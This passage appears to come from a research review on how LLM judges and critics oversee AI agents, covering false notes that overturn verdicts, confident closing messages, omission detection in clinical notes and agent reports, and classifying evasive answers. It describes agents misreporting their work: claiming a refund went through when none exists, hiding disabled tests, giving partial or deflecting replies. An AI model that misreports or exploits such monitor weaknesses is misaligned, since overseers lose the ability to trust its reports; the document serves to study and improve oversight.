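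In one run, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. Without the expert's false note, the judge passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, the judge again confirmed that all 200 records had arrived, but it deferred to the expert and failed the work, with a confidence of 0.70 in that verdict. Across the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, the false note overturned 31% of correct verdicts on average, with a range from 3% to 77%. Even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned 11%.

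A panel of three models, including one of the four judges, then compared a sample of the overturned verdicts with the same judge's work without the note. It found that the judge had searched less thoroughly with the note in only 23% of cases (11% for the two Claude judges). The Claude judges usually looked at the same evidence, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. So the note mostly changed how judges weighed evidence rather than where they looked, but finding an omission depends heavily on where a judge looks.

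The note also came from a supposed expert, not from the agent. In a side experiment, Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error a failed run contained. A note in its instructions led it to mark 77% of the kinds it had left unmarked before, but the figure fell to 43% when the same note appeared as one of the agent's own turns. The note's direction matters too, since an agent is usually trying to get its work passed. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming success overturned fewer correct verdicts (5% to 34%) than notes claiming failure (28% to 61%).

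*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studies how a record with missing entries influences judges. The judges checked answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. They always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new document. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements, after the researchers had removed half of the record's entries. As a result, the line wrongly listed the old document as still in force for 24 outdated citations.

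The false alarms below come from 48 correct answers, each citing a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

| Judge | Outdated citations caught: texts only | With incomplete record | With record and a warning | False alarms: texts only | With incomplete record | With record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 22 | 6 of 48 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 of 48 | 0 | 8 |
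| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 | 9 of 48 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 5 | 6 of 48 | 0 | 1 |

Every judge caught fewer outdated citations with the record than without it. When warned that the record might omit replacements, every judge except Gemma recovered most of that loss, although with so few cases the improvement was statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5. False alarms also increased again. The record was right about those 48 documents, so a judge weighing the record against the texts had no reason to flag more of them after the warning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges probably went back to judging from the texts alone and did not learn to use the record better.

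The record could do this even when everything in it was true. When the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini caught 6 of the 24 citations, GPT-5.5 10, Claude 11 and Gemma none. The reply form may have been part of the problem, because it gave judges no way to report that the record and the texts disagreed. When the researchers added that option, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24, but the other judges rarely or never did.

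A critic that treats an agent's report as a reliable record of the run could stop checking the log and miss whatever the report leaves out. This is a real worry for oversight, but it concerns trust in the report as a source rather than the effect of emphasis. The experiment did not vary how prominent anything was, so it did not test that effect.

### Confidence, length and style

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying only emphasis. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in more and less confident tones, and instructed it to keep the scientific content the same. The six LLM reviewers they tested favoured the confident versions. Rewriting papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers had a smaller effect, which varied between models.

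The cautious versions differed more from the originals than the confident versions did. Hedging expressions rose from 1.5 per 1,000 words in the originals to 13.6 in the cautious versions, while emphatic expressions rose only from 1.9 to 3.2 in the confident versions. The apparent reward for confidence could therefore be partly a penalty for heavy hedging. A reviewer also isn't obviously wrong to give less credit to a result that its authors seem to doubt.

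Macharla Vasu and colleagues also report that reviewers raised substantially different arguments about different versions of the same paper. This is more relevant here than the scores because it suggests that wording can change what a critic examines. But it doesn't show that the critics focused more on the claims the text stressed, and some variation is normal when a model reviews the same paper twice.

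Earlier studies of judges found similar preferences. Brown and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which Feuer and colleagues found that judges prefer long or stylised answers, Lee and colleagues that judges mark down expressions of uncertainty, and Hwang and colleagues that judges give higher scores to answers that appeal to authority. This evidence is indirect, because whether a judge favours confident reports may not predict whether it asks about what they leave out.

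### The agent's final message

An agent's closing message is an obvious place to check whether judges follow what agents stress. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that told customers, for example, that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund. Among failed runs, three judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent closed confidently than when it admitted failing. But an admission is good evidence of failure, so a sensible judge that believed the admissions and was unsure about the other runs would produce the same difference.

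In a small test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite agents' closing messages so that admissions of failure became confident announcements of success, while leaving the agents' actions unchanged. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. This shows that a closing message can mislead a judge, but the test measured the effect of false claims rather than emphasis.

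Other results from the same study suggest that the closing message is not the judges' main problem. Advani measured how well the judges separated false successes from real ones with AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real one. Chance is 0.5. Hiding the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.521, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.573 to 0.551. On a second benchmark, where the agents wrote no closing messages, the best judge scored only 0.54 at separating false claims of success from admitted failures.

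The best experiment on this question found no effect. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) asked judges whether patches written by coding agents resolved reported software problems. The judge saw each of 2,100 patches, from 21 agent configurations, once alone, once with the agent's final message, and once with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. The unrelated message served as a placebo, in case any extra text would affect the judge.

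About 820 of the patches had failed their tests. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each judge wrongly accepted these patches.

| Judge | Own message compared with none | Unrelated message compared with none | Own message compared with unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 | −0.24 | −1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 | −0.73 | +0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 | −0.12 | +0.73 |

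None of these differences is statistically significant, and two of the three judges accepted slightly fewer bad patches when they could read the agent's account. Li had predicted that the account would lead judges to accept more of them. The upper ends of the 95% intervals in the first column are 0.99, 1.67 and 3.51 points, so a large average effect is unlikely for any of the judges.

Failed patches often misled the judges even without a description from the agent. In the main part of the study, where the judges saw only patches, Gemini and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66% of a typical agent's failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The judges made this mistake more often with stronger agents, whose failed patches were presumably more convincing.

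The experiment didn't test emphasis within a message. The judges saw either a whole message or none, and Li didn't vary what came first or how strongly the agent put it. The judges also always had the complete patch, so a message could distract them from part of it but couldn't hide that part. An overseer who relies mainly on a report has much less protection. The judges returned only a verdict and a probability, so we can't tell what they examined before deciding.

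The results are compatible with Advani's rewriting test. Agents' messages as written made no detectable difference to judges who could see the work, but replacing an honest admission with a false claim changed about a quarter of verdicts.

### Where critics' objections land

Reviews of scientific papers show more directly what critics examine, because researchers can trace each weakness a reviewer lists to a place in the paper. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) provides early evidence that critics follow the author. It reports that LLM reviewers relied disproportionately on the limitations that authors had stated, often repeating them word for word, and warns that authors could exploit this by listing trivial weaknesses. The agent in the refund example could do the same by volunteering that the test suite runs slowly. A critic that repeated this complaint would look diligent but be no closer to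 finding the three skipped tests.

More recent papers repeat the point without settling it. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites earlier work for the same tendency. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) also asserts that unguided models gravitate towards the problems authors report themselves, but it mainly measures how many unacknowledged limitations models find. Its benchmark contains 1,905 of these from 414 papers. A model's first ten criticisms covered 18.6% of them with a simple prompt and 32.6% with a prompt for one sceptical critic reasoning step by step. These figures show that critics miss unstated problems, but not that the stated ones drew them away. Testing that would require removing each paper's limitations section and checking whether the critics then found more.

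The newest models behave differently from the reviewers of 2024. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had four current GPT and Claude models review 200 recent conference submissions. On average, 62% of the weaknesses the models raised involved the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from before LLM use was likely to be widespread. Authors put material in an appendix because they consider it secondary, so these critics looked beyond what the authors stressed. They often checked claims in the main text against details deep in the appendix, which is what an overseer would want from a critic reading an agent's report alongside its log. GPT-5, an older model, drew less than 30% of its criticisms from appendix material.

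The comparison overstates how much the models prefer appendices. A weakness counted if any of its evidence came from the appendix, and only 14% rested on the appendix alone. Every submission had an appendix of at least 15 pages, so a critic that spread its objections evenly would place many of them there. The human reviews also covered older papers, some with shorter appendices. Even so, evenly spread objections would be evidence against the idea that critics are led by emphasis.

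However, the models almost never criticised the opening pages, where authors explain why their problem matters, though human reviewers often did. The models may accept the framing that authors put first, or they may mostly raise faults they can check against a number. Ghosh and colleagues didn't alter the papers, so they can't separate these explanations.

The models also often asked for missing evidence, such as significance tests or repeated runs. Nearly any paper could use more of both, so a critic can ask for them out of habit. Such requests are weak evidence that the critic would notice an unusual gap, such as three tests that someone had disabled.

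### A test that would separate the two claims

No published study appears to have varied both what an agent stresses and what it leaves out, and recorded what critics asked about. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) compares questions from human and LLM reviewers, but sorts them by qualities such as depth and usefulness for revision, not by whether they concern a stressed claim or an omission.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. For each of 100 agent logs like the one in the refund example, researchers would write four reports. Two would be complete, and two would leave out a material fact, such as the three skipped tests in that example. One report of each kind would be plain. The other would stress an unrelated claim, such as that refunds in pounds now round correctly, by putting it in the first line, wording it strongly and repeating it at the end. The researchers would add or remove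 neutral sentences to keep all four reports the same length.

A critic reads each report with its log, in a fresh session, and asks exactly five questions. People who don't know which version of the report the critic saw then sort the questions by subject. They could start from the scheme in *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), which links each criticism of a paper to the claims it targets. That scheme covers only claims that appear in the text, so the researchers would need to add a category for the omitted fact.

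The numbers below are invented. Each version of the report draws 500 questions, and those not shown concern other subjects.

| Critic | Subject of questions | Complete, plain | Complete, stressed | Gap, plain | Gap, stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Rounding in pounds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| W | Skipped tests | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| X | Rounding in pounds | 100 | 220 | 100 | 220 |
| X | Skipped tests | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
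| Y | Rounding in pounds | 100 | 220 | 100 | 220 |
| Y | Skipped tests | 10 | 10 | 60 | 58 |
| Z | Rounding in pounds | 100 | 220 | 100 | 220 |
| Z | Skipped tests | 10 | 10 | 60 | 15 |

Critic W misses gaps and ignores emphasis. Critic X follows emphasis, but it misses just as many gaps when the report stresses nothing. Critic Y follows emphasis and still finds most gaps, because its extra questions about rounding replace questions about unimportant matters. Only critic Z supports the claim that an agent can hide a gap by stressing something else.

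If g is the number of questions about the skipped tests, the amount by which emphasis diverts a critic from the gap is

$$D = (g_{\text{gap, plain}} - g_{\text{complete, plain}}) - (g_{\text{gap, stressed}} - g_{\text{complete, stressed}})$$

After subtracting the questions about complete reports, the result is 0 for W and X, 2 for Y and 45 for Z. The subtraction matters because some critics ask about skipped tests whatever they read. Neutral rewriting should help Z find more gaps, but it would do nothing for W or X, which need another way to notice what is missing.

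For plain reports, X produces so few questions about the skipped tests that emphasis could hardly reduce the number, so a result of zero from a critic like X is uninformative. The researchers should use gaps that a critic finds about half the time in plain reports. They would also need more than 100 logs to detect a modest effect. With 100 logs and at most one question about the tests per report, the 95% interval around D for a critic like Y or Z is roughly 15 questions either way.

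The stressed claim also has to be unrelated to the gap. If the agent had stressed that 48 tests passed, a critic that followed the emphasis might well ask how many tests there were and find the three that the agent had skipped. Emphasis related to the gap could therefore help a critic, and would be worth testing in a separate set of reports.

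## Does it help to list what a report should contain?

An overseer can list what a report should contain before reading it, then check for each item. This method, enumerate-then-check, replaces one open question ("is anything missing?") with many closed ones ("does the report mention this?"). It should suit language models, which Chen and colleagues found to be much better at judging one item than at producing a complete list. It also gives an agent less chance to steer the overseer, who writes the list before seeing what the agent emphasized.

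Fox and colleagues tried enumerate-then-check on their clinical notes after several simpler remedies had failed. It worked better than anything else they tested, but the best version caught only 37% of the notes with an omission.

### Remedies that failed

The eight judge designs differed in their use of three of the remedies. On average, having the judge check completeness as well raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.052, having it give a score instead of a verdict raised it by 0.053, and asking it eight times raised it by 0.036. Even with all three changes, the judge flagged notes with an omission barely more often than clean ones.

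Rewording the prompt helped a little. The prompt for Composo's production judge included an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered the detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6% and left false alarms unchanged at 12.1%, which is still above the researchers' 10% limit.

They then used a program called GEPA to search for a better prompt. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a model read an account of the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that score higher. In the main search, GEPA used 45 consultations to improve the prompts and another 20 to choose between them, and the researchers tested the winners on 47 more. The best new prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations but lost 2.3 points on the 47 test consultations. The best new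 prompt for judging a whole note gained 0.4 points on the same 47, far less than the variation between repeat runs.

An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. It scored only 0.546 on the 47 consultations, but the judge had no reasoning budget and could write at most 1,024 tokens, so it had little room to make the list. Fox and colleagues never repeated the search with higher limits. Their results therefore show that rewording the prompt does little for a judge that can't reason first, but not how much it could help one that can.

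### Following one missing allergy

One note in the benchmark left out a patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. The best of the eight ordinary judges missed the omission, and the researchers' enumerate-then-check pipeline caught it. The pipeline works as follows:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically material facts. The allergy becomes one entry in a list of about 39.
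2. Another model removes entries that the transcript doesn't support or that repeat each other, which leaves about 38.
3. The same model grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. The allergy is critical, since a doctor who relied on the note might prescribe the drug.
4. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. The pipeline then takes a second look at the facts marked absent.
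5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The flag includes the allergy, its grade and a quote from where it came up in the transcript. A clinician can check that in seconds, whereas with only a low score they would have to reread the note against the whole consultation.

To find out which part of the procedure matters, Fox and colleagues gave the ordinary judge some of the pipeline's advantages. The scores below are for the same 131 omission pairs.

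| Judge | Runs | Paired discrimination, omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, one score per note | 3 | 0.570 |
| Plain judge with the fact list | 1 | 0.634 |
| Plain judge with more reasoning | 3 | 0.670 |
| Plain judge with both | 1 | 0.699 |
| Pipeline, one verdict per fact | 3 | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about 30% of the gap between the plain judge and the pipeline. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from a single run, and the plain judge's runs ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. Most of the gain came from requiring a verdict on every fact. When the judge had the list but gave only an overall score, it used four different scores across 198 notes, so a single missing fact often didn't change the score.

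The 0.786 score came from a shorter version of the pipeline that skips the second and third steps. The full version scored 0.762, so removing weak entries did not improve the ranking of notes. The full version is still useful because it produces the grades that the final rule uses.

A list also has to be reasonably complete, but beyond that its length seems to matter little. A judge that wrote its own checklist of about 25 items scored only 0.647 on the full benchmark. A simple method modelled on RAGAS, an open-source evaluation library, extracted about 62 facts and scored 0.801 on the 131 pairs, close to the score of the pipeline, which used 39 facts.

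### Why an average hides the missing fact

That simple recipe was still useless as a detector, because it flagged any note that did not fully cover all 62 facts. Hardly any real note does, so it flagged 98.7% of clean notes.

Flagging notes that contain less than a set share of the listed facts can miss a serious omission, because leaving out one of 38 facts lowers the share by only 2.6 percentage points. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. This method can also rank a dangerous note above a harmless one. A note that leaves out only the allergy scores 37/38, or 0.974, while a note that leaves out three trivial facts scores 35/38, or 0.921.

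The rule about critical facts avoids this. Applied to the same pipeline verdicts, it caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% at the same rate. Fox and colleagues devised the rule after seeing these verdicts, which could have inflated its result. But it caught 27.8% of the omissions in the part of the benchmark they had not used to devise it, so there is no sign that they fitted the rule to chance patterns.

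However, the rule is sensitive to how the facts are graded. When the researchers extended it to supporting facts, it caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 35.7% of the clean ones. One author, a physician, regraded ten of the facts that had triggered the rule. The physician called only one critical when grading blind and six after reviewing the context, though all ten seemed clinically material. A "critical" flag is therefore best read as a sign that something deserves checking.

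### Two usable settings

The second method that worked was the prompt from GEPA's earlier search, once the judge had a large reasoning budget. The prompt has the judge list and check the facts in a single call and score the note out of 10. Fox and colleagues ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10.

| | Pipeline with critical-fact rule | Single prompt with reasoning |
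|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the flag contains | The fact, its grade and a quotation | A score below 10 |

How many flags are right depends on how common omissions are. If a share p of reports has an omission, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of correct flags is

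$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

If one report in ten has an omission, the pipeline would raise about 25 correct flags and 24 false ones per 1,000 reports, so about 50% of its flags would be right. The single prompt would raise 37 correct flags and 56 false ones, so about 40% would be right. These shares are rough because the pipeline's false-alarm rate is based on only three flagged notes out of 112. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, so the pipeline's share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 75% down to 26%.

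A report that passes either check is only slightly less likely to have an omission than one that nobody checked. The pipeline would miss 75 of the 100 omissions, so about 8% of the reports it doesn't flag would still have one, compared with 7% for the single prompt. An overseer can use the flags to decide what to read first, but shouldn't assume that an unflagged report is complete.

The pipeline's advantage over a plain judge also shrinks on a Gemini model, where the pipeline's rule caught 22.1% of notes with an omission and the judge caught 16.5%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Much of the pipeline's added benefit there is that its flags name the missing fact.

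The pipeline is poor at finding false statements, because a report can include one without covering any less of the list. Its coverage score had a paired discrimination of only 0.661 on false statements, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt, so the pipeline needs a separate fact-checker.

### Three objections

The pipeline resembles the procedure that built the benchmark, since both used the same model to extract facts from the transcript. It might therefore do well because it looks for the kinds of fact the researchers chose to delete. Fox and colleagues reply that the RAGAS-style recipe did about as well, though it used different prompts and a different model to extract its facts. They also gave the physician author ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

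The first reply largely answers the worry about shared prompts and models. The second is weaker because of the small sample and the physician's role in the study. The researchers acknowledge a deeper problem that neither reply solves. The omission labels still lack an outside check, so they may not match the gaps that matter in practice.

Both methods also fail on the 57 notes that still state the deleted fact somewhere else. The pipeline's rule flagged none of them and the single prompt flagged four. Fox and colleagues point out that in 55 of 61 such cases across the whole dataset, the surviving mention is under a different heading, so someone who reads only the relevant section would miss it. But in 37 of the 61 it is in the assessment and plan, which a careful reader would probably look at, so these cases seem better treated as badly placed information than as omissions. Fox and colleagues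 suggest checking each section of a note separately, but they have not tested this.

The thresholds did not carry over to real notes, which is the most serious objection to using these methods in practice. On the 261 commercial scribe notes, the pipeline caught 51.7% of those with a verified omission but flagged 22.4% of the others. The single prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. If one note in ten had an omission, only about 20% of the pipeline's flags and 18% of the prompt's would be right.

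The pipeline found more facts missing from real notes, an average of 2.0 per note compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the apparent false alarms could also be omissions that the verification panel had missed or considered too minor. When the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, it caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, against 29.9% at 9.8% for the best ordinary judge. This improvement is much smaller than the one on planted omissions, and the researchers did not demonstrate a pipeline setting with a false-alarm rate below 10% on these notes. Still, when the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it usually named the same fact as the panel (34 of 45 notes, according to an automatic comparison of the wording).

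Anyone using enumerate-then-check on agents' reports would likewise have to set the threshold using real reports of the same kind, including some that people have carefully checked and found complete.

### What material a judge needs

Both methods rely on a transcript that contains everything the note should record. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption about a collection of background texts and compares three ways of measuring how much of the relevant content an answer covers.

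Their entailment metric splits the answer and the background texts into single statements, drops the irrelevant ones, and checks whether any statement in the answer implies each statement in the background. For *a* answer statements and *c* background statements, this takes 2*ac* + *c*(*c* − 1) comparisons, or 3,160 when *a* is 20 and *c* is 40. Their question-and-answer metric generates questions about the texts, answers them from each text separately, and compares the answers to each question. Their end-to-end metric gives a model the answer and all the background texts and has it list the covered and missing facts.

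Dejl and colleagues tested the metrics on passages that contradict each other, where an answer giving only one side is incomplete. The best end-to-end version agreed with the known labels 85% of the time, the best question-and-answer version 81%, and the entailment metric did worse. The end-to-end version is one simple call, but its prompt asks for a list of facts, like the single prompt that worked on clinical notes. That may explain why it did so well when Fox and colleagues' ordinary judges failed. A checker is also less likely to overlook one side of a direct contradiction than a summarizer is to leave it out, because the other side points to it.

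On the dataset with longer texts, the question-and-answer metric was significantly better for three of the five models tested. It also depended less on the choice of model. Agent logs are even longer, which favours breaking the task into parts.

Omissions can be detectable without a list if they are large enough. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, compared the words in French medical reports with those in their summaries, using a small language tool that runs on an ordinary processor. The method flagged 88% of the incomplete summaries, and 93% of its flags were right. But the researchers had made those summaries from reports with about half the sentences removed. It is much harder for an overseer to notice that an agent's report leaves out three skipped tests.

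A plain list of facts can also be the wrong standard, because some facts are interchangeable and others count only in the right order. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GAMUT, a set of 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, such as how to prepare the dish in the picture. A model researched each question on the web and drafted a rubric, which trained staff corrected. A rubric entry can require a single fact, every item on a list, a minimum number of items from a list, a sequence in the right order, or a relationship between two things. Fixed rules turn each rubric's entries into an average of 15 separate checks.

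The order of events matters for agents too. An agent could run the tests, then edit the code again, and truthfully report both actions. An overseer checking the report against a list of separate facts would find nothing missing, but one that also checked the order would see that nobody had tested the final version.

GAMUT also weights its checks by importance, and the most important group makes up 60% of the score. If that group has six checks, missing one lowers the score by 10 points out of 100, compared with 2.6 in an unweighted average over 38 facts. But missing two of six checks in the middle group also lowers the score by 10 points, so even a weighted score can't replace a rule about critical facts.

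Missing content was the main failure in GAMUT. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Two judges from different companies ranked all 14 models in the same order, so a good list seems to make average scores reliable. That agreement doesn't show that either judge would reliably catch a missing fact in a single answer.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what judges could see when looking for errors in a text. It tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on 1,100 claims. Without the source document, their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the document, it was between 0.775 and 0.795, so the weakest judge with the document did much better than the strongest without it. The paper did not test omissions, but the source should matter even more for them,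 since the missing fact is not in the report.

One of their shortcuts was to show judges only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judges still found 98% of the errors that they found with the full source. But this shortcut would be risky for omissions, because choosing sentences by how close they are to the report's claims tends to discard whatever the report doesn't mention. In the refund example, a judge might still see that three tests were skipped, if the line saying that 48 passed also mentions them. The judge probably wouldn't see the earlier step where the agent disabled those tests.

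An overseer can miss omissions even when it sees the source. In *RGDT-Bench* (2026), fifteen LLM judges saw the task, the reasoning, the decision and a rubric describing what a full justification needs, but they struggled to tell complete justifications from incomplete ones without a list of the specific grounds.

### Where the list comes from for an agent

An agent's overseer has no consultation to transcribe, so the list has to come from somewhere else. It could come from the task specification, with one item per requirement. This would expose an agent that quietly ignored part of its instructions, but it would miss problems that nobody foresaw. For example, a request to fix how refunds are rounded probably wouldn't mention disabling tests.

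A model that writes the list may also invent requirements. Models did this when writing program tests in Chen and colleagues' *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, and their tests rejected 58% to 92% of correct programs. Discarding every set of tests that failed a program known to be correct reduced this to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. An overseer could similarly try a checklist on reports known to be complete and drop the items that those reports fail. That would reduce false alarms but would not add items the checklist lacked.

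The action log is the closest thing to a transcript. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation by Hasan and Biswas to tie an agent's status reports to the commands it ran, the file changes it made, and checks of the system's state. In the refund example, the changes to the test files would show that the agent had marked three tests as skipped.

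Most of a log is unimportant, though. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 coding sessions and found that the average report left out 90.6% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so most of these omissions are ordinary summarising. The grading step would take far more work than it does for a medical note.

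*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) suggests deciding whether a missing fact matters by comparing the instructions a reader would give with and without it. If learning about the skipped tests changes the next instruction from "release it" to "fix the foreign-currency refunds", the fact matters.

A list built from the log would still lack anything the agent never encountered, such as a defect in a file it didn't open. Comparing the log with a list of all the files would show that the agent hadn't read the file, but not what was in it. Logs that record only actions are also poor at confirming outcomes, since they may show that the agent ran the tests but not how many passed.

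A domain checklist is a set of standard questions for a type of job. For software, it might include how many tests exist and how many passed, failed or did not run. The answers would reveal the three skipped tests even if no one suspected that any had been skipped. Experts could write the checklist once and use it for many agents. It would miss facts specific to one job, such as a customer's plan to start selling abroad next week. If developers trained agents against a fixed checklist, the agents might also learn to answer its questions well and leave out other things.

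The last option is to have another agent do the job independently, without seeing the first agent's report, and use its findings as the list. This could reveal defects in files that the first agent never opened. It takes about as much work as the original job, and two agents built on the same model may overlook the same things. The second agent wouldn't know what the first one had done, so it could find that the suite has 51 tests but not that the first agent had disabled three.

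A second report is also a poor answer key when a good report could take many forms. Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary to a news article lowered a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge started flagging correct sentences, probably because the reference didn't mention them. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. An overseer should therefore use a second agent's findings to decide what to look up in the first agent's log, rather than count every difference between the two reports as an omission.

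## Can models recognise evasive answers and thin arguments?

A critic can check a reply against the question, just as it can check a report against a checklist. If an overseer asks an agent which tests failed, the reply should name them, and the critic can look for the names without first drawing up a checklist. Researchers have studied evasion mostly in politicians and company executives, who are asked hard questions in public and whose answers are transcribed.

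### Nine kinds of reply

Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 6* on a contest they ran in SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions. Entrants had to classify answers that four US presidents gave in interviews. The organisers collected 287 interviews from 2006 to 2023 and used ChatGPT to split questions with several parts into single ones. Three trained annotators checked the splits and labelled the 3,445 resulting question-answer pairs at two levels.

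| Clarity | Type of reply | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | Gives the requested information outright |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Leaves the listener to infer the information |
| Ambivalent | General | Answers too vaguely to settle the question |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives only some of the information |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on the subject, then makes a different point |
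| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Refuses to answer |
| Clear non-reply | Claiming ignorance | Professes not to know |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means |

Suppose an overseer asks the refund agent, "Which tests failed after your change?" Three tests failed, all on refunds in foreign currencies. A partial answer would be "The test for refunds in euros." A deflection would be "Those tests rely on an old rounding library, which the shop should replace." A general answer would be "A few unusual cases needed attention."

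The deflection and the general answer clearly name no tests. The partial answer is short, specific and on topic, and a reader who sees only the question and the reply can't tell that two more tests failed.

The annotators almost always agreed on whether an answer was a clear reply or a clear non-reply (kappa 0.97). They agreed less when distinguishing ambivalent answers from clear replies (0.71) or from clear non-replies (0.65), and least when distinguishing general answers from implicit ones (0.43).

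The organisers scored entries by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The best of 41 teams scored 0.89 on the three levels of clarity, and the best of 33 scored 0.68 on the nine types. The organisers first reported that their own best baseline scored 0.68 on both tasks. According to *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, 2026), they later revised the baselines to 0.82 for clarity and 0.57 for types, so the best entries beat them by 0.07 and 0.11. The scoring was also generous, because the organisers accepted any label that at least one annotator had chosen.

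The same team, TeleAI, won both tasks. Its system had a model choose one of the nine types and sent doubtful cases back with definitions and examples of the labels the model was likely to confuse. It then looked up the clarity level for the chosen type in the table, instead of judging clarity directly. Four of the top seven teams also worked out the type first. This method resembles enumerate-then-check because it replaces one broad judgement with several narrower ones. But the teams differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from their ranking how much the method helped.

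### Which evasions get through

Tran Tan and Dinh Thien broke down the results of their best system, Grok-4-Fast with reasoning, on 308 answers from an earlier part of the dataset. Recall is the share of answers of each type that the model labelled correctly.

| Type of reply | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claiming ignorance | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Explicit | 0.80 | 0.73 |
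| Declining | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Deflection | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Implicit | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| General | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Dodging | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Partial | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Many of these mistakes would matter little to an overseer. When the model mislabelled a dodge, 68% of the time it called the reply implicit, general or a deflection, and any of those labels would still tell the overseer that the reply wasn't clear. The serious mistake is to accept an unclear answer as clear. The model did this with 42% of implicit answers, apparently because it assumed that an answer that was on topic was also direct.

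Kawada (2026), in *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, gives a full breakdown of errors on the same 308 answers, using the model GLM-4.7. If every answer except a clear reply counts as a fault, Kawada's figures give a detection rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 29%. Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, trained a much smaller model for the contest. Its detection rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 33%, counted the same way.

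About 89% of the flags from Kawada's system were right, partly because about three quarters of the 308 answers were unclear. Company executives give non-answers to only about 11% of analysts' questions, according to a 2021 study by Gow and colleagues. At that rate, only about a quarter of the system's flags would be right. Nobody appears to have measured the rate for AI agents answering an overseer, and the interviews and earnings calls discussed below include no replies from agents.

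Kawada's system also shows how a better contest score can make a detector worse for oversight. The model first labelled each answer and gave its confidence. If the confidence was below 95%, it reviewed the label. It changed a clear reply or non-reply to ambivalent if it judged that reasonable readers could disagree about what the speaker had said. It changed an ambivalent answer to clear if it judged that the first substantive sentence answered the question.

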